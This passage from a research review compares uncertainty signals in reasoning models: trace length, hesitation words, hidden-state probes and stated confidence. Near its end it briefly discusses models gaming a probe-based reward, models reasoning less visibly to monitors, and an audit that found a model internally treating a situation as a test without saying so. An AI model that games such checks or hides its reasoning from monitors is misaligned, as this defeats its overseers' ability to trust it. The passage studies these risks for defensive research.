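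Althoubi attributes the conflict with Devic and colleagues to the format of the questions. Length had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on mathematics problems with open answers, but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. A hard mathematics problem takes more steps to solve, so solution length varies a lot even in an ordinary chat model. On a trivia question, a chat model may write a few sentences whether or not it knows the answer, and reasoning training could be what makes the length vary. If so, both findings are correct for the questions each study used. But Althoubi's benchmarks didn't include trivia, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

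Guessing also lowers AUROCs on multiple-choice questions. If a model guesses, its right guesses look the same as its wrong ones, and no signal in its output can separate them. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *c* the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share of questions it knows is

*K* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

and the best possible AUROC is

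*K* ÷ *a* + ½ × (1 − *K*) × *c* ÷ *a*

The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew. A perfect signal ranks all of these correctly against the wrong answers. The second term is half the share that were lucky guesses, because the signal ranks those correctly only half the time. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of one set of four-option science questions right. By this formula, it knew the answers to 18% of the questions, more than half of its right answers were lucky, and no signal could score above 0.735. All eight models scored higher on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. The ceiling there was at least 0.98, so guessing can't explain low signal scores.

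Length's AUROC also fell more than any other signal's outside MATH-500. On Althoubi's other four benchmarks together, it was 0.079 to 0.220 lower, depending on the model. This works out to an average AUROC of about 0.75 for the reasoning models and 0.72 for the others, so length may be a slightly better signal for reasoning models on other tasks. Length has no parameters to fit, so the drop reflects differences between the benchmarks rather than a learned rule that failed to generalize.

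A length threshold set on one benchmark would also be unreliable on a harder one. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 5,251 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. A reader who learned from MATH-500 to distrust traces longer than 10,000 tokens would probably distrust most of the AIME answers, although 72% of them were right.

### Difficulty or doubt

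As with short answers, a longer trace might indicate only that a problem is hard. Devic and colleagues sorted 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, as rated by another language model, and found that trace length still predicted errors better than chance within each level. But problems with the same rating can differ in difficulty.

A stricter control is to compare answers to the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times, and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. The difficulty of the problem can't explain this gap. Doubt could, but an error can also make the trace longer. A model that makes an early mistake may run into contradictions and need thousands of tokens to look for the cause, or may repeat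 itself until it reaches a limit.

On some tasks, answers with longer traces score slightly higher. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models had to identify the causal relationships described in a text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of its answers with the shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The correlation between length and score was below 0.2 for every model and statistically significant for only two. Longer traces may help on a task like this because a model that keeps reading finds more of the causal links.

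Braun and colleagues tested the effect of lengthening a trace without adding information. They first recorded Gemma 4's answers to 24 simple questions, such as what colour snow is, without a trace. They then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and checked that the model would still give the same answers.

Using length to measure doubt would suggest that the model had become much less sure that snow is white. The padding also distorted measures based on token probabilities. Total uncertainty over the trace rose with every number, while average uncertainty fell because the next number in a count is easy to predict. The experiment shows that the same certainty can go with very different lengths, but it doesn't show that natural length is uninformative, because the model didn't write the padding itself.

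Some other signals of uncertainty may work only because they track length. Braun and colleagues sorted their reasoning models' answers into ten groups by length and measured AUROCs within each group. The AUROC for length fell from 0.69 overall to 0.52 within groups, because the answers in each group are about equally long. TokUR, which measures how much a model's predictions change when researchers add noise to its weights, fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Semantic entropy fell by only about 0.02, so most of what it detects isn't length.

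### Counting hesitation words

"Maybe" and "wait" often come at points where the model could have continued in several ways. Devic and colleagues call a token a forking token if the model's next-token probabilities are, on average, widely spread where it appears. They counted how often the 50 tokens with the widest spread appeared in each OpenThinker2 trace. This count had an average AUROC of 0.738 across the ten datasets, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting only the best single token gave 0.724, and on seven of the ten datasets that token was "maybe". They picked the best token for each dataset after seeing the results, so the 0.724 is somewhat inflated.

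Longer traces contain more hesitation words. The correlation between the number of forking tokens and length was typically above 0.8, so the count may add little information beyond length. Althoubi tested this with words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. The number of these words had an AUROC of 0.807. After a statistical correction removed whatever length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. Althoubi concludes that hesitation counts are a proxy for length.

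The correction may remove too much. If "wait" starts another round of checking, hesitation makes the trace longer, so removing the effect of length also removes part of the effect of hesitation. For Gemma-3-12B, the corrected AUROC was 0.148, so either extra hesitation is a strong sign of a right answer in that model, or the correction overshoots. A simpler control, dividing the number of hesitation words by length, left Qwen3-8B with an AUROC of 0.611, which is weak but above chance.

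*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also found a small difference in hedging between right and wrong traces after adjusting for the model, the problem and the length of the trace. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69). On a second set of problems, the estimate was 0.82 more, but the interval ran from 0.82 fewer to 2.45 more. Self-corrections were about equally common in right and wrong traces on both sets.

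That last result makes sense if corrections sometimes succeed. A model that writes "wait" and then fixes a mistake is more likely to end with a right answer, while one that writes "maybe" and moves on leaves the doubt unresolved. *SELFDOUBT* applies this idea in its hedge-to-verify ratio, which compares how often a trace expresses doubt with how often the model explicitly checks its work. The ratio needs only the text of one trace, so it can be used with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

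### Hesitation after the answer is settled

A model that writes "wait" near the end of a trace usually keeps its answer, although the word suggests that it might change it. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They marked every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could have stopped.

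| Model | Traces with one answer | Times proposed | Times with two different answers | Times with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 84% | 8.6 | 16.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 6.0 | 11.3 | 23.5 |
| R1-Distill | 88% | 4.7 | 11.2 | 16.7 |

In more than four-fifths of the traces, the model proposed only one answer and stated it about five to nine times before stopping. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" followed at least half of the proposals before the final one. Most of these words therefore came after the model had found its final answer, and they usually weren't a sign that the answer was in doubt.

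The number of answers a model proposes is more informative than any single "wait", since models proposed answers about two to four times as often when they changed their answers. Cheng and colleagues don't compare these counts for right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear how well the counts would identify errors.

Hesitation seems to depend on the model's confidence. Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal. They took the average difference between the hidden states for high and low ratings, and added or subtracted that difference while the model was writing. Adding it cut the probability that the next word was a hesitation by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

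Without this intervention, the model's rating correlated only weakly with whether it stopped (0.15 across all traces and 0.22 within a single trace). A model can write "wait" because its confidence is low, but also for other reasons, such as a habit of checking every answer several times.

### Where models get the word "wait"

As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent. This led to reports that the model had had an "aha moment" and learned to reconsider. Kou, Hou and colleagues (*Inherited, Not Invented*, 2026) traced "wait" through the training of many open models and found that reinforcement learning rarely introduces it.

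One study examined 18 models that had gone through reinforcement learning directly from a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 43 points, but 17 of the models still wrote the word less than once in 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero improved from 11% to 91% on the benchmark but wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word when their developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, and the median rate was 3.5 uses per 1,000 tokens. A model can therefore reason well and make mistakes without writing "wait", so the absence of the word means little unless the model is known to use it.

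If a model already uses the word "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the method. The OLMo-3 base model wrote "wait" 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens, and its developers' reinforcement learning raised this to 12.4. Kou and colleagues applied their own version of GRPO to the same base model for 400 steps, and the rate fell slightly. When OLMo-3 had already gone through SFT and preference training, reinforcement learning barely changed the rate (3.9 before, 4.5 after).

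The form of the word can change too. In the base model, 89% of the uses were written "Wait,". After reinforcement learning, only 38% were, and "Wait no" and "Wait, wait" had become more common. A program that searched only for the original form would have missed most of the uses after reinforcement learning.

### "Wait" compared with a neutral word

Kou and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can remove the word "wait". They fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. They then trained it for 400 steps with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 41% to 78%, and the model no longer used "wait" at all in 3 million tokens.

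To test whether training removes any verbal habit that doesn't help, the experiment was repeated with "Next,", a filler that expresses no doubt. Reinforcement learning removed most uses of "Next," as well, leaving 12%. In the runs that had started with "Wait", the use of "Next," rose almost fivefold while "wait" disappeared.

The token limit also favored shorter answers. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, and average length fell from 2,466 to 767 tokens during training. But the word "wait" still almost disappeared when Kou and colleagues raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished answers.

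A reward for correctness alone can therefore remove a hesitation word. The result may not apply to models in which the word often leads to a correction. The small model had learned the word from a few hundred examples, and if it rarely led to a correction, dropping it would have had little effect on accuracy.

### Planted errors

If reinforcement learning makes "wait" more than twice as common, the word might lose its connection to mistakes. To test this, Kou and colleagues took the beginning of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had OLMo-3 continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

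| | After an error | After correct steps | Likelihood ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 2.9 | 0.74 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. After training, the model wrote "wait" more often whether or not it had made an error, but the increase was much larger after an error, so the word became a slightly better sign of one. Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite. In the version of OLMo-3 that had gone through SFT first, reinforcement learning did not change the link between errors and revision words much.

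Most uses of "wait" may still follow correct steps, because most steps are correct. If one step in ten contained an error, then at the rates in the table, 21% of the base model's uses and 24% of the trained model's would follow an error. The test covers only arithmetic slips that the researchers planted, which may be easier to notice than a model's own misconceptions. It also measures errors in a step, not in the final answer, and a "wait" that catches a slip makes the final answer more likely to be right.

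Measuring how often a model actually revises something is harder, because it requires a judgment about meaning. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts and two language models label the same 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revised an earlier step.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
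| Experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First AI judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second AI judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The two AI judges gave the same revision rate for the trained model but disagreed about the base model, where the first judge labelled many sentences as revisions that the experts did not. Someone relying only on the first judge would conclude that reinforcement learning had halved the rate of revision, when the experts' labels show a large increase. The first judge's overall agreement with the experts was fairly good (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect; the second judge scored 0.71), so checking overall agreement would not have revealed the problem. The rates are rough because they come from only 60 sentences.

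### Rewards and penalties on the trace

Raters and reward models often mark a final answer down for sounding unsure. Traces are usually not penalized this way because, as *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only a correct answer and not the validity of the steps. A model can write "maybe" repeatedly and still receive the full reward. This may be why hesitation remains common in traces while hedges are rare in final answers, though the small model that stopped writing "wait" shows that the word can disappear even without a penalty.

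Long traces take a lot of compute, however, and some developers train models to shorten them. This can also reduce hesitation indirectly, since a shorter trace has less room for it. Whether length remains a useful cue depends on which traces shrink most. Suppose right answers take 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 6,000. If training halves every trace, the wrong ones are still longer and the AUROC doesn't change. If it shortens every trace to 1,500 tokens, length no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A penalty that applies only to traces above some limit would be closer to the second case, because it would mainly shorten traces for problems where the model had trouble.

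The steering experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some idea of what a penalty on overthinking might do. When they pushed the models towards high confidence partway through a trace, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and proposed their answer about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy. When they applied the same push from the start, the models also worded their proposals more confidently. The models still made about as many mistakes, but with shorter traces and fewer signs of doubt.

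## Probes on hidden states compared with what the model says

Even when a reasoning trace shows little doubt, a probe on the model's hidden states may detect an error. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) summarises the early evidence. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models can learn to predict whether they know the answer to a question. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), and later Orgad and colleagues, trained probes that predict from hidden states whether a statement is true or an answer is wrong.

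More recent studies examine whether a probe does better than the model's stated confidence. A probe could rank answers more accurately, assign them more realistic probabilities, or both.

### Forecasts of news events

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that its developers had trained to predict news events. For each question, the model reads news articles, writes a reasoning trace, and gives an answer with a probability. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the answer would turn out right. They tried all 36 layers, several positions in the trace and three ways of combining the hidden states of different words, then chose one probe.

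On 3,020 answers to new questions, the probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated probability did (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758). The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 0.75, it was right 44% of the time.

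The equal AUROCs suggest that the probe's scores held little information here beyond what was in the model's stated probabilities. The two differed in scale because the probe was fitted to labelled answers, while the stated probabilities weren't adjusted using those labels. Using the labels to convert a stated 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would probably close most of the calibration gap on similar questions. On questions from two other news sources, the probe was still better calibrated, though by less (0.064 compared with 0.089 for one, and 0.140 compared with 0.178 for the other).

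Probes also ranked answers better than stated confidence did in two general-purpose models. The AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence in GLM-4.5-Air, and 0.768 and 0.669 in GLM-4.7-Flash. Some traces revealed the answer or a probability before the probe's cutoff. Without those traces, the probe's lead was 0.110 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 in GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

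Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time from the forecasting model's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those the reasoning trace changed no more than it does between repeated runs. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of the 107 cases. The hidden states therefore reflected an influence that didn't appear in the trace, but the stated probability reflected it too, which is how the researchers found these cases.

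### Which questions the model knows

Factual questions give probes a clearer advantage. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, reading the hidden state between the reasoning trace and the answer. They then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on three collections that it had not seen. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

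| Questions | Model's accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also ranked answers better. On EntityQuestions its AUROC was 0.913 compared with 0.812, and on NQ-open it was 0.826 compared with 0.705. A second model, Ministral-3-8B, showed the same pattern, but its probe's AUROC on SimpleQA was only 0.628. When a model gets nearly everything wrong, a probe can have a low ECE just by giving every answer a low score.

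Yet when Xi and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of several answers to the same question, it did about as well as picking the most common answer. To see how, suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, naming the capital of Switzerland correctly nine times and a minor footballer's birthplace correctly once. Suppose also that a probe gives all ten answers about Switzerland a score of 0.9 and all ten about the footballer 0.1.

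This probe is perfectly calibrated. The 10 right and 10 wrong answers form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the other 18, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. But it can't identify which of the ten birthplaces is right, because it gives them all the same score, so its AUROC within each question is 0.5.

Xi and colleagues' probe mostly recognised which questions the model could answer, and only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, lower than its overall scores.

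That is still a useful warning for someone who receives a single answer, but it is less useful to a system that has to choose between candidate answers. It also leaves open whether the probe detects anything an outsider couldn't infer from the question, since a person who knows football might guess which birthplaces a model is likely to have missed.

The probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions either. When Qwen chose the same wrong option on an exam question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

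### Training a model to state the probe's score

Only someone with access to the hidden states can use a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the model to state the probe's score itself, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD:

1. The model answers each training question 20 times, with a trace and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe scores every answer.
3. The researchers replace the stated number with the probe's score, both in the trace and after the answer.
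4. Another language model rejects traces whose wording no longer fits, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
5. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

One question was which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow, but Qwen answered York with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training example kept York but changed the confidence to 66. This teaches the model to claim less confidence in this kind of answer, but doesn't teach it the right answer.

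After training, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across the other three collections. When the researchers fine-tuned it without replacing the numbers, the average across those three stayed at 0.522. The best version gave all answers to a question the same number, the average of the probe's scores for them, which lowered the ECE on the other collections to 0.099. This is consistent with the probe mainly picking up information about the question.

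The same study also adjusted the original model's stated confidence using TriviaQA labels. This gave an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA, as good as the probe's, but 0.274 elsewhere. So a fair adjustment removes the probe's calibration advantage on familiar questions but not on new ones.

Xi and colleagues also tried replacing the stated number with the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. This share estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe does, but training on it worked less well, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other collections. Their explanation is that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's score because that score depends on the model's own hidden state. The observed accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation one question at a time.

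ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final confidence number directly on correctness, without a probe. Its ECE on the other collections was slightly higher than Probe-SD's 0.125, but it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.815 compared with 0.783. It was less consistent, however. When the trace also mentioned a confidence, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

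### Detecting a mistake without predicting the outcome

A probe can detect an earlier error almost perfectly and still not help predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four instruct models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one of the earlier results with a wrong one, such as a value ten times too large. They also tested one of the models with reasoning switched on.

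In every case, the best probe distinguished contexts with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Probes trained without one type of error still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. Yet the instruct models didn't hedge once in 258 outputs each, and with reasoning on, only 1% to 2% of outputs contained a hedge. When asked for their confidence, the models nearly always gave one of two extreme values, and answers with the high value were wrong about as often as answers with the low one. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, however, OLMo-3 often wrote "wait" after a planted error.

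The same probes couldn't predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. They respond to nearly every planted error, whether or not the model recovers from it.

This negative result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Goel and colleagues trained the probes to detect planted errors, so probes trained to predict failures might do better. There were also few failures to predict. A failure counted only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem, and the instruct models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean versions. Each condition seems to have had 86 problems, so no instruct model could have had more than about 27 failures per condition.

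The probes show that information about the error was present, but not that the model used it. The paper's title goes further, suggesting that the models knew about the errors but didn't say so. When the researchers had models redo the wrong step, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of traces, down from at least 96%, but accuracy did not improve to match.

### Readers trained on the same labels

Most of these comparisons give the probe an advantage, because it is trained on thousands of labelled answers and the model's stated confidence usually isn't. A fairer comparison is with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the information was in the text, even if people missed it and the model's stated confidence didn't reflect it.

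Xi and colleagues tested a similar classifier that combined trace length, the number of hesitation words, stated confidence and token probabilities. For Qwen, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, compared with 0.825 for stated confidence alone and 0.928 for the model trained with Probe-SD. On the other datasets, it scored 0.697, slightly below stated confidence alone (0.715). Combining the cues helped on familiar questions, but the benefit did not carry over to new ones.

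#### The wording of the question

A text classifier may be able to predict from the question alone whether a model's answers will be inconsistent. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers to each question from five Qwen2.5 models. They trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answers would disagree with each other more than usual, not whether they would be right. They compared the probes with a text classifier that used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones.

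In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the word counts did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. The probe did better at deeper layers. At its best layer, its average AUROC was 0.88 on factual questions, compared with 0.81 for the word counts, and 0.79 on mathematics, compared with 0.64. These gaps are somewhat overstated because they use the best of 21 layers and leave out tests in which the probe never beat the word counts. Most of what these probes predict on factual questions therefore seems predictable from the question's wording.

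Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence depends on the form of the question. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and for a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the three were only −0.07 to 0.25. The number was 90 or higher in 87% of cases. A probe's advantage over stated confidence may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of question.

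After they had adjusted the signals' scales, stated confidence and the probe were equally well calibrated on 842 questions, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.034. The probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which they measured by resolution:

resolution = average of (accuracy in the answer's bin − overall accuracy)²

In the first ECE example near the start, half the answers were in a bin with 80% accuracy and half in one with 40%. Each bin was 20 points from the overall accuracy of 60%, so the resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. A model that is 60% sure of everything has a resolution of 0. In Ghosh and colleagues' test, resolution was 0.032 for stated confidence, 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for agreement between ten samples. In forecasting, the probe was better calibrated but no better at ranking, so probes don't always have the same advantage.

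#### The first words of the answer

Kirin compared probes with stronger readers on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same layers several times for each word. The model answered logic puzzles by labeling a statement true, false or unknown.

An earlier version of Kirin's test read the hidden states up to the line with the final answer. But 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may only have been checking a finished answer. The new test used just the first 48 tokens of each answer and left out answers that already stated a conclusion. The AUROCs for predicting whether the eventual answer would be right were:

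| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.641 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

DeBERTa, a language model designed to classify text rather than write it, did as well as the probe when given the same 48 tokens, but this result depended on how the answers were graded. Some answers named more than one option, and when Kirin judged them by the first option instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. The test set also had only 45 wrong answers.

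Kirin generated a second set of harder puzzles to check whether the probe was only recognising difficult questions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for token probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof. The probe still had some information about individual answers, since it scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle. But the text classifiers did about equally well, with 75% for word counts and 72% for DeBERTa.

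They may all have been detecting how soon an answer reached its conclusion. The wrong answer got there sooner in 78% of the 237 pairs in the whole second set. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, which is close to chance. The visible sign of an error in these puzzles was therefore an early conclusion, whereas in most of the studies of reasoning traces it was a long trace. On school mathematics problems, the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly.

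#### Reading another model's text

*Grounding Probes* (2026) applies its probes to the hidden states of a second model, called the observer, instead of those of the model that wrote the text. The observer reads a finished response together with its source material. On a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data, the probes detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Length alone gave AUROCs of 0.515 on summaries, 0.482 on descriptions and 0.712 on answers.

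Such a probe can detect only what is in the text it reads. The task may suit this approach because a reader can check each claim against the source material. When a model answers from memory, the observer can check the answer only against its own knowledge.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained an entire language model to read a question and a response and estimate the chance that the response was right. Its AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of stated confidence on the kind of questions used in training, and 0.078 higher on other kinds. This comparison is more demanding than most because the stated confidence came from a model trained with reinforcement learning to be calibrated. Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that hidden states contain information that models' stated confidence leaves out. But their estimator is a separate model that reads the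 finished text, so the result also shows how much a well-trained model can infer from that text.

Probes sometimes outperform classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify which capabilities each of 220 misleadingly worded requests called for. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the misleadingly worded aspect correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text classifiers. The labels don't concern whether an answer is correct, but the test shows a situation in which hidden states should help, when a text's meaning differs from its wording. Among the tests of correctness, only Kirin's directly compares a probe on the answering model with fine-tuned models that read the same text, and there the probe is not reliably better.

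### New tasks and new error rates

Probes seem to transfer fairly well between similar tasks. Xi and colleagues' probe lost little calibration when moved from TriviaQA to other factual questions. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary mathematics problems and tested it on harder competition problems. The probe read Qwen3-8B's hidden state just before the final answer and had an AUROC of 0.894. The best measure that didn't use hidden states, based on token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.752.

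Probes transfer less reliably between different kinds of task. On mathematics, Xi and colleagues' factual probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct. Naboulsi's general truthfulness probe failed completely on citations.

A probe's probabilities tend to become unreliable before its ranking of answers does, because the probe also learns how common errors are in its training data. *Grounding Probes* trained its observer probes on a collection in which about a third of responses contained a hallucination. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.088 across the whole collection, but it reached 0.121 within a single task. A user can tolerate this when deciding which answers to check first, but not when relying on 0.8 to mean 80%.

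As Xu and colleagues trained their estimator for longer, its error kept falling on the training questions. But on other kinds of questions, the average squared error of its predictions rose from 0.184 to 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 every time.

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which detail is false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that score each entity, such as a person's name, as either supported or invented. They were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from several models, some of them long texts and others short replies to trivia questions. The main test used 2,000 new prompts that called for long answers.

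Two further tests used medical questions and mathematics problems, neither of which had appeared in training. Mathematical solutions contain no entities to label, so the researchers scored each solution by the token the probe rated most suspicious. The lack of entities also makes mathematics a strict test of whether the probe has learned about errors in general or only about invented names.

### Access to the weights

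Running a probe on the model that wrote an answer requires its hidden states, which companies don't normally provide with their commercial models. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) compared probes with stated confidence in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. After the model had answered, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. Kale could test only stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

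The gap between probes and stated confidence may be smaller in commercial models, because they seem to make better use of the work they have just done when they state their confidence. On mathematics, the AUROC of their stated confidence rose from 0.61 before solving the problem to 0.77 afterwards. In the open models, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

People without access to a model's hidden states have two partial substitutes for probing them. They can run an observer model on the finished text, as in *Grounding Probes*, or they can read a probe's score in the text itself if the developer has trained the model to state it, as Xi and colleagues did. Both methods depend on a model that someone has trained for the purpose, and Xi and colleagues had to configure a separate probe for each model.

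### After further training

Post-training doesn't seem to erase the signal that probes use. Ghosh and colleagues' best probes predicted inconsistent answers to factual questions with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 to 0.88 for the instruct version. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded both right answers and calibrated confidence. Probes on competition mathematics then had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.894 without this training. The model's stated confidence also improved. After the researchers rescaled it, it was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an expected calibration error of 0.125 compared with 0.143.

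If developers reward a model whenever a probe rates its answer as likely to be right, the probe can become unreliable. The model can increase its reward by answering better, but also by producing hidden states that the probe associates with right answers while making the same mistakes. The probe would then fail in the same way as a reward model that gives high scores to wrong answers because they sound convincing.

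Xu and colleagues used a reward that avoids the simplest version of this problem. Along with points for a right answer and the required format, the model received

−(estimated confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the estimator gives a wrong answer 0.9, the model loses 0.81 points, but if it gives 0.1, the model loses only 0.01. A model that can't solve a problem therefore does best to write a response that the estimator recognises as wrong. That is close to the opposite of a reward for sounding certain.

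They also retrained the estimator after each round on new answers from the updated model, to keep up with changes in the model's writing. On the kind of questions used in training, the retrained estimator's AUROC was up to 0.043 higher than that of an estimator trained on the answers of an ordinary RLVR model. However, the signs of error only had to be detectable by the estimator, so a human reader might not notice them.

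This reward works only on questions whose answers the developer can check. On other questions, the estimator's output would be the only reward available, and the model could again increase its reward by making that output wrong.

### Use in safety work

Developers can inspect their own models' hidden states, and Anthropic does so mainly to find unwanted behaviour rather than factual errors. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that reading a model's outputs and reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden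 states.

A probe finds only what someone has trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the hidden state.

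Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed cases in which the model's hidden states represented the situation as a test, but its output didn't mention this. The method's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a plausible description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods.

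## Training models to hedge when they are unsure

A probe can detect doubt that a model's text leaves out, but readers benefit only if the text expresses it. Probe-SD trains a model to state a probe's score. Other methods change the hedges themselves or reward the model for stating realistic confidence. How easy it is to make the text express doubt depends partly on whether the model's hidden states represent an answer's tone separately from how likely the answer is to be right.

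### A direction that controls hedging

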